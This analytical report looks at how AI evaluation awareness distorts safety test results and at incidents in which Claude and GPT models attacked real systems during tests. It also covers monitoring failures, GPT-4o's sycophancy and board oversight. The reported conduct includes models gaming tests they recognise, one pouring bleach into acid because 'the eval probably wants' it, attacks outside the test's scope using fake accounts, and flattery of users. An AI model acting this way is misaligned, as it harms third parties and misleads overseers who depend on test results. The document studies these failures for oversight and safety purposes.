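### Whether awareness changes the score

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on 11 tasks in which something in the scene makes a harmless instruction dangerous. In one, the operator asks for a buffer solution, but the two stock bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. Each task had six versions, from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated robot arm. In early trials, models often suspected a test if the hazard appeared at once, so Alt put one or two routine jobs before it.

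DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model whose reasoning is fully visible, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it showed signs of awareness and 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) also acted unsafely less often when they showed signs of awareness. Alt warns that, if the pattern holds generally, simulated tests will underestimate how often robots act unsafely in real use. But Alt writes that awareness "does not appear to systematically influence outcomes".

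These statements are compatible because the percentages compare groups of episodes that may differ in more than awareness. Across the models with visible reasoning, signs of awareness appeared in 19% of episodes that called for a single answer and 6% of episodes in which the model controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek's rate of unsafe actions was 2% in the simplest chat version and 80% in the simulator. The episodes with signs of awareness therefore probably include a larger share of easy cases, so they could look safer even if awareness had no effect.

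Awareness of a test can also make a model behave more safely or less safely. If the model tries to please its testers, the effect depends on what it thinks they want. In one of the bleach episodes, DeepSeek suspected in its reasoning that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the right behaviour might be to refuse. It then guessed that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured.

If DeepSeek had recognised half of its test episodes as tests, and that awareness had caused the whole 15-point gap, the measured rate would be 7.5 points too low, which is far less than the difference between chat and the simulator. But this calculation counts only awareness that the model put into words, and it can't be repeated for the most widely used models in the study. OpenAI's models returned too little reasoning to judge, and Claude Fable 5.2 returned only summaries, which contained no sign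 of awareness.

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo gave no formal assessment of the model's alignment, partly because the model very often said that it was being evaluated. Apollo tested early versions shortly before Anthropic released the model in February 2026. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but it concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time. Anthropic told readers not to treat the tests as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Apollo was right to withhold an assessment, because a clean result would have been accurate but almost worthless as evidence of alignment.

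### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested how well several models could break into simulated computer networks, and it deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) points out that the safeguards that normally block hacking were off, so the test did not reproduce the conditions of a public release. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test, to accept it. The code was never accepted, and investigators found no real-world harm. UK AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs it reviewed, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

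Mythos 5 recognised that it was in a test, but it wrongly described the people it was attacking as simulated "personas". The obvious explanation is that it would have stopped if it had understood that the maintainer was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude models also reached real systems after testers told them they were in a simulation.

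Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation for the institute. They restarted the task from a summary of the model's work, written just before it submitted the code, and simulated what happened next. They added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack was harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with 16 additions. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

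So the belief that the target was simulated cannot fully explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 used a kind of motivated reasoning, adopting whatever conclusion let it continue the task. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. The researchers recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has described its surroundings as simulated. That seems sensible, since otherwise a model could get any bad result discounted by claiming to be in a simulation.

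They then built 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When models refrained, their reasoning gave some indication of why.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
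| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked impractical. A more capable model with the same tendencies might well have gone ahead.

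Järviniemi and colleagues say that they cannot confidently credit better alignment for the improvement from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. The later Anthropic models showed much more awareness that they were being tested.

Anthropic's account is slightly more favourable to its training, suggesting that improved alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% with its predecessor.

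Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.1 is about 100 times the institute's. The two tests used different scenarios and counted different things, so both figures can be correct. The institute's own results showed a similar contrast. In the restarted version of the original incident, Mythos 5.1 often attacked in situations where, if asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. That version began with the attack already under way, which may make it harder for a model to turn back. So 0.3% is not a general rate of misbehaviour for Mythos 5.1, even in hacking tests.

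### Better training or better detection

The formula for the measured rate gives a rough estimate of how often Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise a test for awareness alone to explain its low attack rate. Suppose training had changed only its ability to recognise tests. It would then attack in 60% of the runs it did not recognise as tests and, at best, in none of the runs it did. To attack in 0.3% of runs overall, it would have to recognise 99.5% of them. If it recognised 90%, the same overall rate would mean it attacked in 3% of the remaining runs, still only a twentieth of Mythos 5's rate.

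Test awareness can therefore explain the whole improvement only if the model recognised the test in almost every run. This makes it likely that training caused some of the improvement, but does not prove it. The model could have recognised tests without mentioning them, and it may have been most suspicious in the runs that offered the best chance to attack.

A better experiment would vary test awareness within the same model. Researchers can sometimes suppress the internal activity that goes with recognising a test. If Anthropic did this to Mythos 5.1 and reran the institute's 100 scenarios, a rate that stayed near 0.3% would favour the training explanation, while a rise towards 60% would favour awareness. A rate in between would suggest that both contributed.

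Testers could also run the reverse experiment, without access to the model's internals, by telling Mythos 5 at the start that it is in an alignment test. If its attack rate then fell close to zero, that would show that awareness alone could produce the improvement, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.1. If Mythos 5 kept attacking at its usual rate, the awareness explanation would look much weaker.

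Sorting the existing transcripts by whether the model mentioned a test takes less work but is less informative, for the same reasons as in the robot study. Evidence from real use would probably come too late, after a new model had replaced Mythos 5.1.

### More realistic tests

The most direct response is to make tests harder to recognise. In the robot study, models showed fewer signs of awareness when they worked step by step than when they gave a single answer, so longer, more natural tasks may help. UK AISI has also tried to build realistic alignment tests. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, but evaluation awareness remained an unsolved problem.

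Realistic tests are becoming harder to build as models improve. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reported that Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. In the later comparison of eight models, Astra correctly said in 89% of runs that its tools had returned fabricated results, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and fewer than 10% for GPT-5.5. Astra's 32% attack rate could therefore overestimate how often it would attack a real network. The result still has some meaning, because the attacks broke Astra's instructions. But the institute left Astra out of its restarted version of the Mythos 5 incident because it could not be confident in the results.

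A test also has to be safe. The original hacking test used the real internet, which made it more realistic than any simulation but put a maintainer at risk.

### Tests drawn from real use

A company can test a model on real conversations instead of imitations. Researchers at OpenAI (Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having a new model write a replacement. Everything before that answer is authentic, so the model has less reason to suspect a test.

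Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced as many as nine messages at the end of each conversation, the identity of the model that had written the original still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed. A company should therefore compare models on conversations from the same source, or it may mistake a difference in the material for a difference in the models. The finding does not show that the new model could tell it was in a test.

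Developers are better placed to use this method than outsiders, who have to rely on conversations that users have made public. It suits common problems, such as flattery or false claims to have finished a task. It is much less useful for rare catastrophes, because a million ordinary conversations may not contain a single opportunity for one. It also works less well for agents, because a tester cannot safely repeat a payment or a file deletion just to see what a new model would do. The tester has to simulate the consequences, and the model may notice that they are simulated.

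### Reading the model's internal activity

*Interpretability* researchers try to work out what a model is computing by examining its internal activity, which could reveal awareness that the model never puts into words. Studies cited by Li and colleagues have found signals of evaluation awareness in the internal activity of open-weight models. Other studies strengthened or suppressed such signals, which changed how safely the models behaved. Those interventions are the best evidence that awareness can cause a change in behaviour rather than just accompany it.

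Anthropic already uses internal readouts when it audits its models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated investigator examined the readouts from each audit conversation, and an AI judge scored them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of conversations reached that level, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

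The 43% figure estimates how often awareness mattered to some choice, but not whether it made that choice safer or more dangerous. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Anthropic has published something close to $a$ but not $r_1 - r_0$. The objection is fair, because a reader needs both to correct the audit results. Anthropic encourages Claude to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. If that training had fully succeeded, a high $a$ would not distort the audit results, but confirming this would require measuring $r_1 - r_0$.

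Even the estimate of $a$ is uncertain, because nobody has an independent record of what a model has recognised to check the readouts against. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". The results of suppressing awareness are also hard to interpret, because the same internal activity might contribute to caution in general. A model that behaved worse after the intervention might have become less cautious as well as less suspicious that it was being tested.

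These doubts matter less when a company uses internal readouts to catch bad behaviour as it happens. A monitor that catches only some of the bad behaviour can still be useful, because the company can stop the cases it catches. Correcting a safety score is harder because the company would also need to know how many cases the monitor misses.

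## Harm in a company's own records that it had not noticed

A company can have evidence of harm in its records for months without noticing it. In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had the transcripts, which log what a model wrote and did at each step, but nobody there knew about the break-ins until late July.

### Transcripts nobody had read

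On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, a Claude model had entered the systems of one of three real organisations.

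All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, which Anthropic believes all belonged to security firms that scan new packages. In the sixth, an internal research model broke into a third company's application.

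The earliest of these runs dated from April. Staff found all three incidents by the day after they started looking. Irregular had not known about the open connection either, and the two victims that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was still under way (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*).

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) explains why nobody had noticed. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally ran only automated checks on a sample of test transcripts afterwards. In April it had begun a company-wide effort to harden its defences, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It was also expanding its monitoring of the AI agents that its staff use. These efforts overlooked tests, especially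 those built by outside partners. The oversight is understandable, since a test with a fictional target seems like a safe way to measure danger.

Checking a sample would probably have missed these incidents anyway. If reviewers had picked 10,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, the chance of picking none of the six would have been

$$\left(1-\frac{6}{141{,}006}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.65$$

Reviewers who checked a sample of 10,000 runs would therefore have found no bad runs about two times in three, even if they recognised every bad run they saw. By the rule of three, they could then have concluded that the rate was at most 3 in 10,000. That limit would have been correct, but about seven times the rate that Anthropic later found. They would have needed to check about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total, for a 95% chance of including at least one of the six bad runs.

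This calculation is only an illustration, because the six runs were not independent. Four shared one scenario and one confusing name, and all six depended on an open connection. If reviewers had sampled whole scenarios at the same 7% rate, they would have had three bad scenarios to find instead of six bad runs, and would have missed all three about 80% of the time. But an engineer who checked whether Irregular's test machines could reach the internet might have found the problem in an afternoon.

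The rate also depends heavily on the conditions of the test. In the AI Security Institute's hacking test, the models had an open route to the internet from the start. The share of reviewed runs with unsanctioned actions was about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate of six in 141,006, although the institute counted a wider range of actions. eWeek reports that Mythos 5 took all but two of the unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's rate is therefore a poor guide to how a model behaves when it can reach real systems.

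### An incident the first search missed

Anthropic's July review missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because they had many to cover and wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. In one of the missed transcripts, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system and read one person's personal information. Anthropic had therefore been wrong to write in July that the earliest incidents dated from April.

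Nobody had found the January transcript, although anyone who opened it could have seen fairly easily that something was wrong. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A scan picked out 9.2 million that contained signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that the search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others of similar or worse severity.

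People could not have read all these transcripts by hand. At ten minutes each, 9.2 million transcripts would take one person about 770 working years, and the longest ones would probably take more than ten minutes. The seven incident runs each contained 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model. A developer has to use AI models to read its records, so what it knows about them depends on how well those models read them.

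The wider search found all four known incidents, which is only weak evidence that it would find unknown ones. A search with a 50% chance of detecting each serious incident would find all four about 6% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, finding all four rules out only detection rates below about 47%. Staff also knew what the four incidents looked like when they designed the search. A better check would be to hide invented incidents among the transcripts, without telling the people who run the search, and count how many they find.

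Anthropic tested three of the incidents on the monitor it uses to review transcripts after the fact. The monitor would have flagged two, but probably not the Mythos 5 incident, which worries Anthropic most. The wider search, a different system, found that incident. But it started from signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed harm that left no such signs.

### Transcripts read and misjudged

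Staff had read the transcripts of the first three incidents before the July announcement, and they got the facts mostly right but the explanation wrong. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model in a test. On this account, the models attacked real systems because they believed, arguably reasonably, that the systems were simulated, so the main remedy would be to fix the test environments.

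By 31 August, Anthropic had also identified two possible faults in the models themselves, and on 9 September it made them its main finding. One was *biased reasoning*, or interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action. The other was *recklessness*, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even if it could cause harm. Anthropic had the same transcripts in July, but had largely taken the models' written reasoning at face value. It now wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

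The new diagnosis came largely from experiments. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output that the model had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but while working on its task during the incident, it clearly read new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its actions.

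The researchers also reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model noted this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, as before. Telling it bluntly that the system was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route. Anthropic rightly found this only partly reassuring, because real systems do not usually come with such a statement.

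The internal research model is perhaps the best example of how a correct reading of a transcript can mislead. The model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, and in July Anthropic listed this among its reasons for "cautious optimism", though it also warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. When researchers later reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original stop was therefore unusual, which a single transcript could not show.

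The September diagnosis is better supported than July's, but it may change again. Mythos 5's internal activity gave only weak evidence that it doubted its own statements, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The day after publication, the company corrected the number of outside systems the research model had entered, from several to one.

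Automated monitors flagged some training tasks as flawed, for example because a model could earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of these warnings as false alarms, which kept the flawed tasks in use for longer. More monitoring would not have solved that problem, because the monitors had already flagged the tasks correctly.

### What the tests before release had shown

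In the June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic said the model behaved roughly as well in alignment tests as Claude Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Claude Mythos Preview and better than all earlier Claude models. The card also said that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, and that its internal activity suggested it knew these were wrong. Anthropic therefore knew about the tendency but badly underestimated it. In September, it described Mythos 5 as seemingly an outlier for poor performance on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic conceded that its auditing before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe.

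The company had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has now simulated such exercises in 150 runs. It also built coding tasks that a model could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its test environment. The table gives the share of hacking runs with a severely harmful action and the share of coding runs with an attempt to cross the boundary.

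| Model | Severely harmful action, hacking exercise | Attempt to cross the boundary, coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7, so they look like a return to the usual range after one bad model. In the coding tasks, Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate than Mythos 5, although Anthropic's text describes Mythos 5 as the worst. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of the released models that Anthropic tested, including Mythos 5, attacked the simulated platform.

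Anthropic advises caution about the exact rates. An AI auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test. Nobody knows how often the same conditions, such as an impossible task with unclear limits, arise in real use. The two newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore unsure how worrying a rate of about 30% is. The gap between Mythos 5 and the others is more informative, because all of them faced the same kind of auditor.

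The earlier tests also influenced which model people received. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with a few tasks designed to teach the model to respect limits, for instance by rewarding it only if it accepted that a task was impossible. The version trained without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it as Mythos 5.

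The company is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake, which it attributes to "imperfect information". In a later experiment, it took a checkpoint from midway through training and trained it with a wider set of such tasks. Anthropic then scored this experimental model and Mythos 5 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The experimental model averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1. When Anthropic chose between the two versions, any employee who tried them could notice the difference in usability, but the difference in safety was too small to distinguish from noise in the tests.

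### Whether Anthropic could have known sooner

Anthropic found three incidents within a day of looking, using transcripts it already had, so it could learn about this kind of harm quickly once it knew what to look for. But it looked only because a rival, OpenAI, had disclosed an incident. Anthropic describes its review as proactive but acknowledges that the disclosure prompted it. Neither Irregular nor the victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

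Anthropic's search took a day, so the delay came mainly from having no obvious reason to search. The company believed that its tests were offline and so had not looked for attacks over the internet. It has since added monitors that halt a test or training run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. It should not need a rival's disclosure to notice this problem again, but it might need one to notice a different problem.

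The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report incidents begin when a company knows about them, and it treats Anthropic's report as evidence of how hard it is to find out. That is only partly right, because the first three incidents were quick to find and the hard part was making sure there were no others. The legal point still matters, because a company that never searches its records may never learn of an incident it would have to report.

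### Why the company that searches looks worse

The number of incidents the public hears about depends on the company's conduct after the harm as well as on its models:

$$\text{published} = \text{occurred} \times \text{share found} \times \text{share of those disclosed}$$

Anthropic searched widely and published what it found, so its public record now includes four incidents. A company that had eight incidents but never searched for them would have a clean record. This selection effect makes published incidents a poor basis for comparing companies, at least until they all search in a similar way. The Next Web had earlier reported breaches at three AI companies that involved the same vendor, so similar transcripts may well exist elsewhere.

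METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties. This is mildly reassuring and more informative than no report. But Anthropic's first search missed an incident, so an initial scan can't rule out such hacking.

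## How safety information reaches executives and the board

When a company finds something worrying in its transcripts, the finding has to reach the people who decide whether to release the model. It gets shorter at each step because no director can read thousands of transcripts, but the lost details are often those a director would need to judge how far to trust the rest.

### From transcripts to one sentence

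In a hypothetical example, testers run an AI agent 2,000 times, and it gets around a permission check in 14 runs. They disagree about six more runs, in which the agent may just have misread its instructions. One tester wants to delay the release. Nobody has tested how the agent behaves when working with other agents.

| Step | What the next person reads | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | The agent bypassed a check in 0.7% of runs | The six disputed runs, and what happened in the 14 |
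| Safety team's judgement | Low risk, similar to the last model | The margin of error |
| Release recommendation | Release, with monitoring | The tester who wanted to wait |
| Board summary | Risks remain low | The lack of any test with several agents |

Each line is a defensible summary of the one before, and nobody has lied. But a director who reads only the last line could not tell this model from one that passed every test.

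Real summaries can be almost as short. In the executive summary of its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave one overall conclusion for chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment. It said that the model did not advance beyond the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risks "remain low given our current mitigations". The card gives the details later, but a reader can't tell from this conclusion which judgement was the closest call. The conclusion also relies on the earlier assessment of Mythos Preview, so any mistake there would carry over.

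Safety frameworks remove more information when they require a yes-or-no verdict on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a safety team thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed one. The team records "not crossed", which leaves out the 20% estimate. A board that receives five such verdicts sees five clean results, but if each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%.

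For severe harms, "more likely than not" is also a poor place to draw the line. If extra protections cost $C$ and would avert a loss $L$ when the model has in fact crossed the threshold, they are worth having whenever the probability $q$ of a crossing satisfies

$$q > \frac{C}{L}$$

If a loss would be 20 times the cost of preventing it, the company should act once the loss is 5% likely. Anthropic did something like this in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons.

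Anthropic judged that Opus 4 fell short of a different threshold, for automating AI research. It therefore described its pilot report on the model's sabotage risks as "not currently load-bearing" under its policy (Anthropic, 2025), but wrote the report anyway for practice. One advantage of thresholds is that a company sets them before it has a finished product to sell. But a small change in an uncertain estimate can decide whether a whole set of duties applies.

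### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of why the company released the update.

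OpenAI had run automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It had also run A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version while others keep the old one, and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. In-house experts had also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour felt slightly off.

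None of the experts explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and some worried more about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. So the company missed the problem partly because it lacked information and partly because it failed to use what its staff knew.

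OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users had responded well. The quoted wording suggests that good results justified release by default, and that the testers had to make the case against it without being able to name what was wrong.

The numbers were also less independent of the model's training than they looked. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. The A/B tests counted the same kind of ratings, so a model trained to win approval would tend to do well on them whether or not it had improved.

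A calculation with invented figures shows how little such a test can add. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw of this kind. User trials look good for 90% of flawed updates and 80% of sound ones, while experts feel uneasy about 50% of flawed updates and 10% of sound ones. After a good trial and an uneasy expert, the odds of a flaw are

$$\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{0.9}{0.8}\times\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.63$$

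which is a probability of about 38%. The vague unease multiplies the odds by five, and the good trial barely moves them.

Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's biggest mistake appeared to be letting automated tests and user trials overrule the experts' vibe checks. That looks right for this release, but we know about this case because the experts turned out to be right. OpenAI does not report how often they had felt uneasy about updates that proved harmless. If they felt uneasy about half of those too, their unease would have been little use as a warning.

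OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative or user trials look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy. Both changes seem useful, but OpenAI did not say who had made the original decision or whether the experts' doubts had reached its executives. This failure was easier to detect because it was common and easy to see. Early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear by the first Sunday.

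### Asking the staff

Anthropic faced the opposite problem in February 2026, when it had few useful numbers left. Its safety framework then included a threshold, called ASL-4 for AI research and development, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the tests meant to show that a model was below this threshold, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

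Anthropic had already included such a survey in its May 2025 system card for Opus 4. In the Claude Opus 4.5 card that November, it reported that none of 18 employees thought the model could completely automate an entry-level research or engineering job. Those earlier surveys supplemented other tests, but for Opus 4.6 Anthropic relied mainly on the survey.

The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. If the company ought to act at 5%, it could not tell from this survey whether to act.

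Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer. Anthropic followed up with them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then stated in its risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

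Following up was reasonable, since people do misread survey questions. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so it would not have caught misreadings that made the risk look lower. METR saw summaries of the follow-ups and found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. Anthropic told participants at the top of the survey that it was a main input for ruling ASL-4 in or out, and it put the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this could nudge people towards lower estimates. Other biases could raise the estimates. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

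METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because it had other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of such automation. An executive deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have evidence from public use. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi also accepted the decision to release the model but wrote that the system for making such decisions had broken down, though every other company's was worse.

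Two months later, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one within three months. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but this time it did not talk to them. It still concluded that the model was below the threshold. Publishing the unadjusted answers was an improvement because it let readers see the disagreement.

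Staff surveys deserve some weight because employees who use a model every day see it do real work, which few benchmarks include. METR suggests a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option below 1% or a free choice of percentage, which would make the answers more useful. But many employees own shares in the company, and all of them know which answer would be convenient.

### What OpenAI's board knew in 2023

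On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that on several occasions Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which left it unable to tell how well they worked. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), Altman once told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

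OpenAI disputes this picture. Its new chair, Bret Taylor, said an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not lead to Altman's dismissal. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. In *The Economist*, Taylor and his fellow director Larry Summers added that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months.

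These accounts could both be right, because the review addressed why the board dismissed Altman, while Toner's complaint was about what the board could know. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check how far it examined what Altman had told the board about safety.

Somebody at OpenAI already knew each of the facts in this dispute, whether managers withheld them or simply failed to mention them. A director could have learned the launch date by asking, and Toner reportedly did learn about the approvals that way. But nobody had worked out how likely GPT-4 was to cause serious harm, so the directors could not have learned that from any document or from even a completely candid chief executive.

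### The incentive not to find out

Companies can also choose to remain ignorant. Suppose a test costs $c$ and has a chance $q$ of revealing a serious problem. If it does, the company gains $B$ by fixing the problem early but pays $D$ in delay, bad publicity and legal exposure. It profits from running the test only if

$$q\,(B-D) > c$$

When $D$ is larger than $B$, the company is better off not running the test, even if it is free. Harm to outsiders affects this calculation only to the extent that the company expects to pay for it.

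$B$ is large for problems that users would soon discover anyway, because the alternative is a public failure like GPT-4o's. The incentive to look is weakest for harms that are rare or hard to trace back to the model. Incentives do not fully determine what a firm looks for. Anthropic, for example, widened its search for break-ins when it could have stopped. But incentives can keep a test from being run even if nobody decides against it, because a busy team can keep putting other tests first.

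### What directors owe under Delaware law

Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both Delaware corporations, so their directors have a *Caremark duty*, named after a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. As the Delaware Supreme Court restated the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up a system for reporting risks to them, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. In both cases a plaintiff has to show bad faith, so honest incompetence is not enough. In 2023 a Delaware court held that executives owe a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility.

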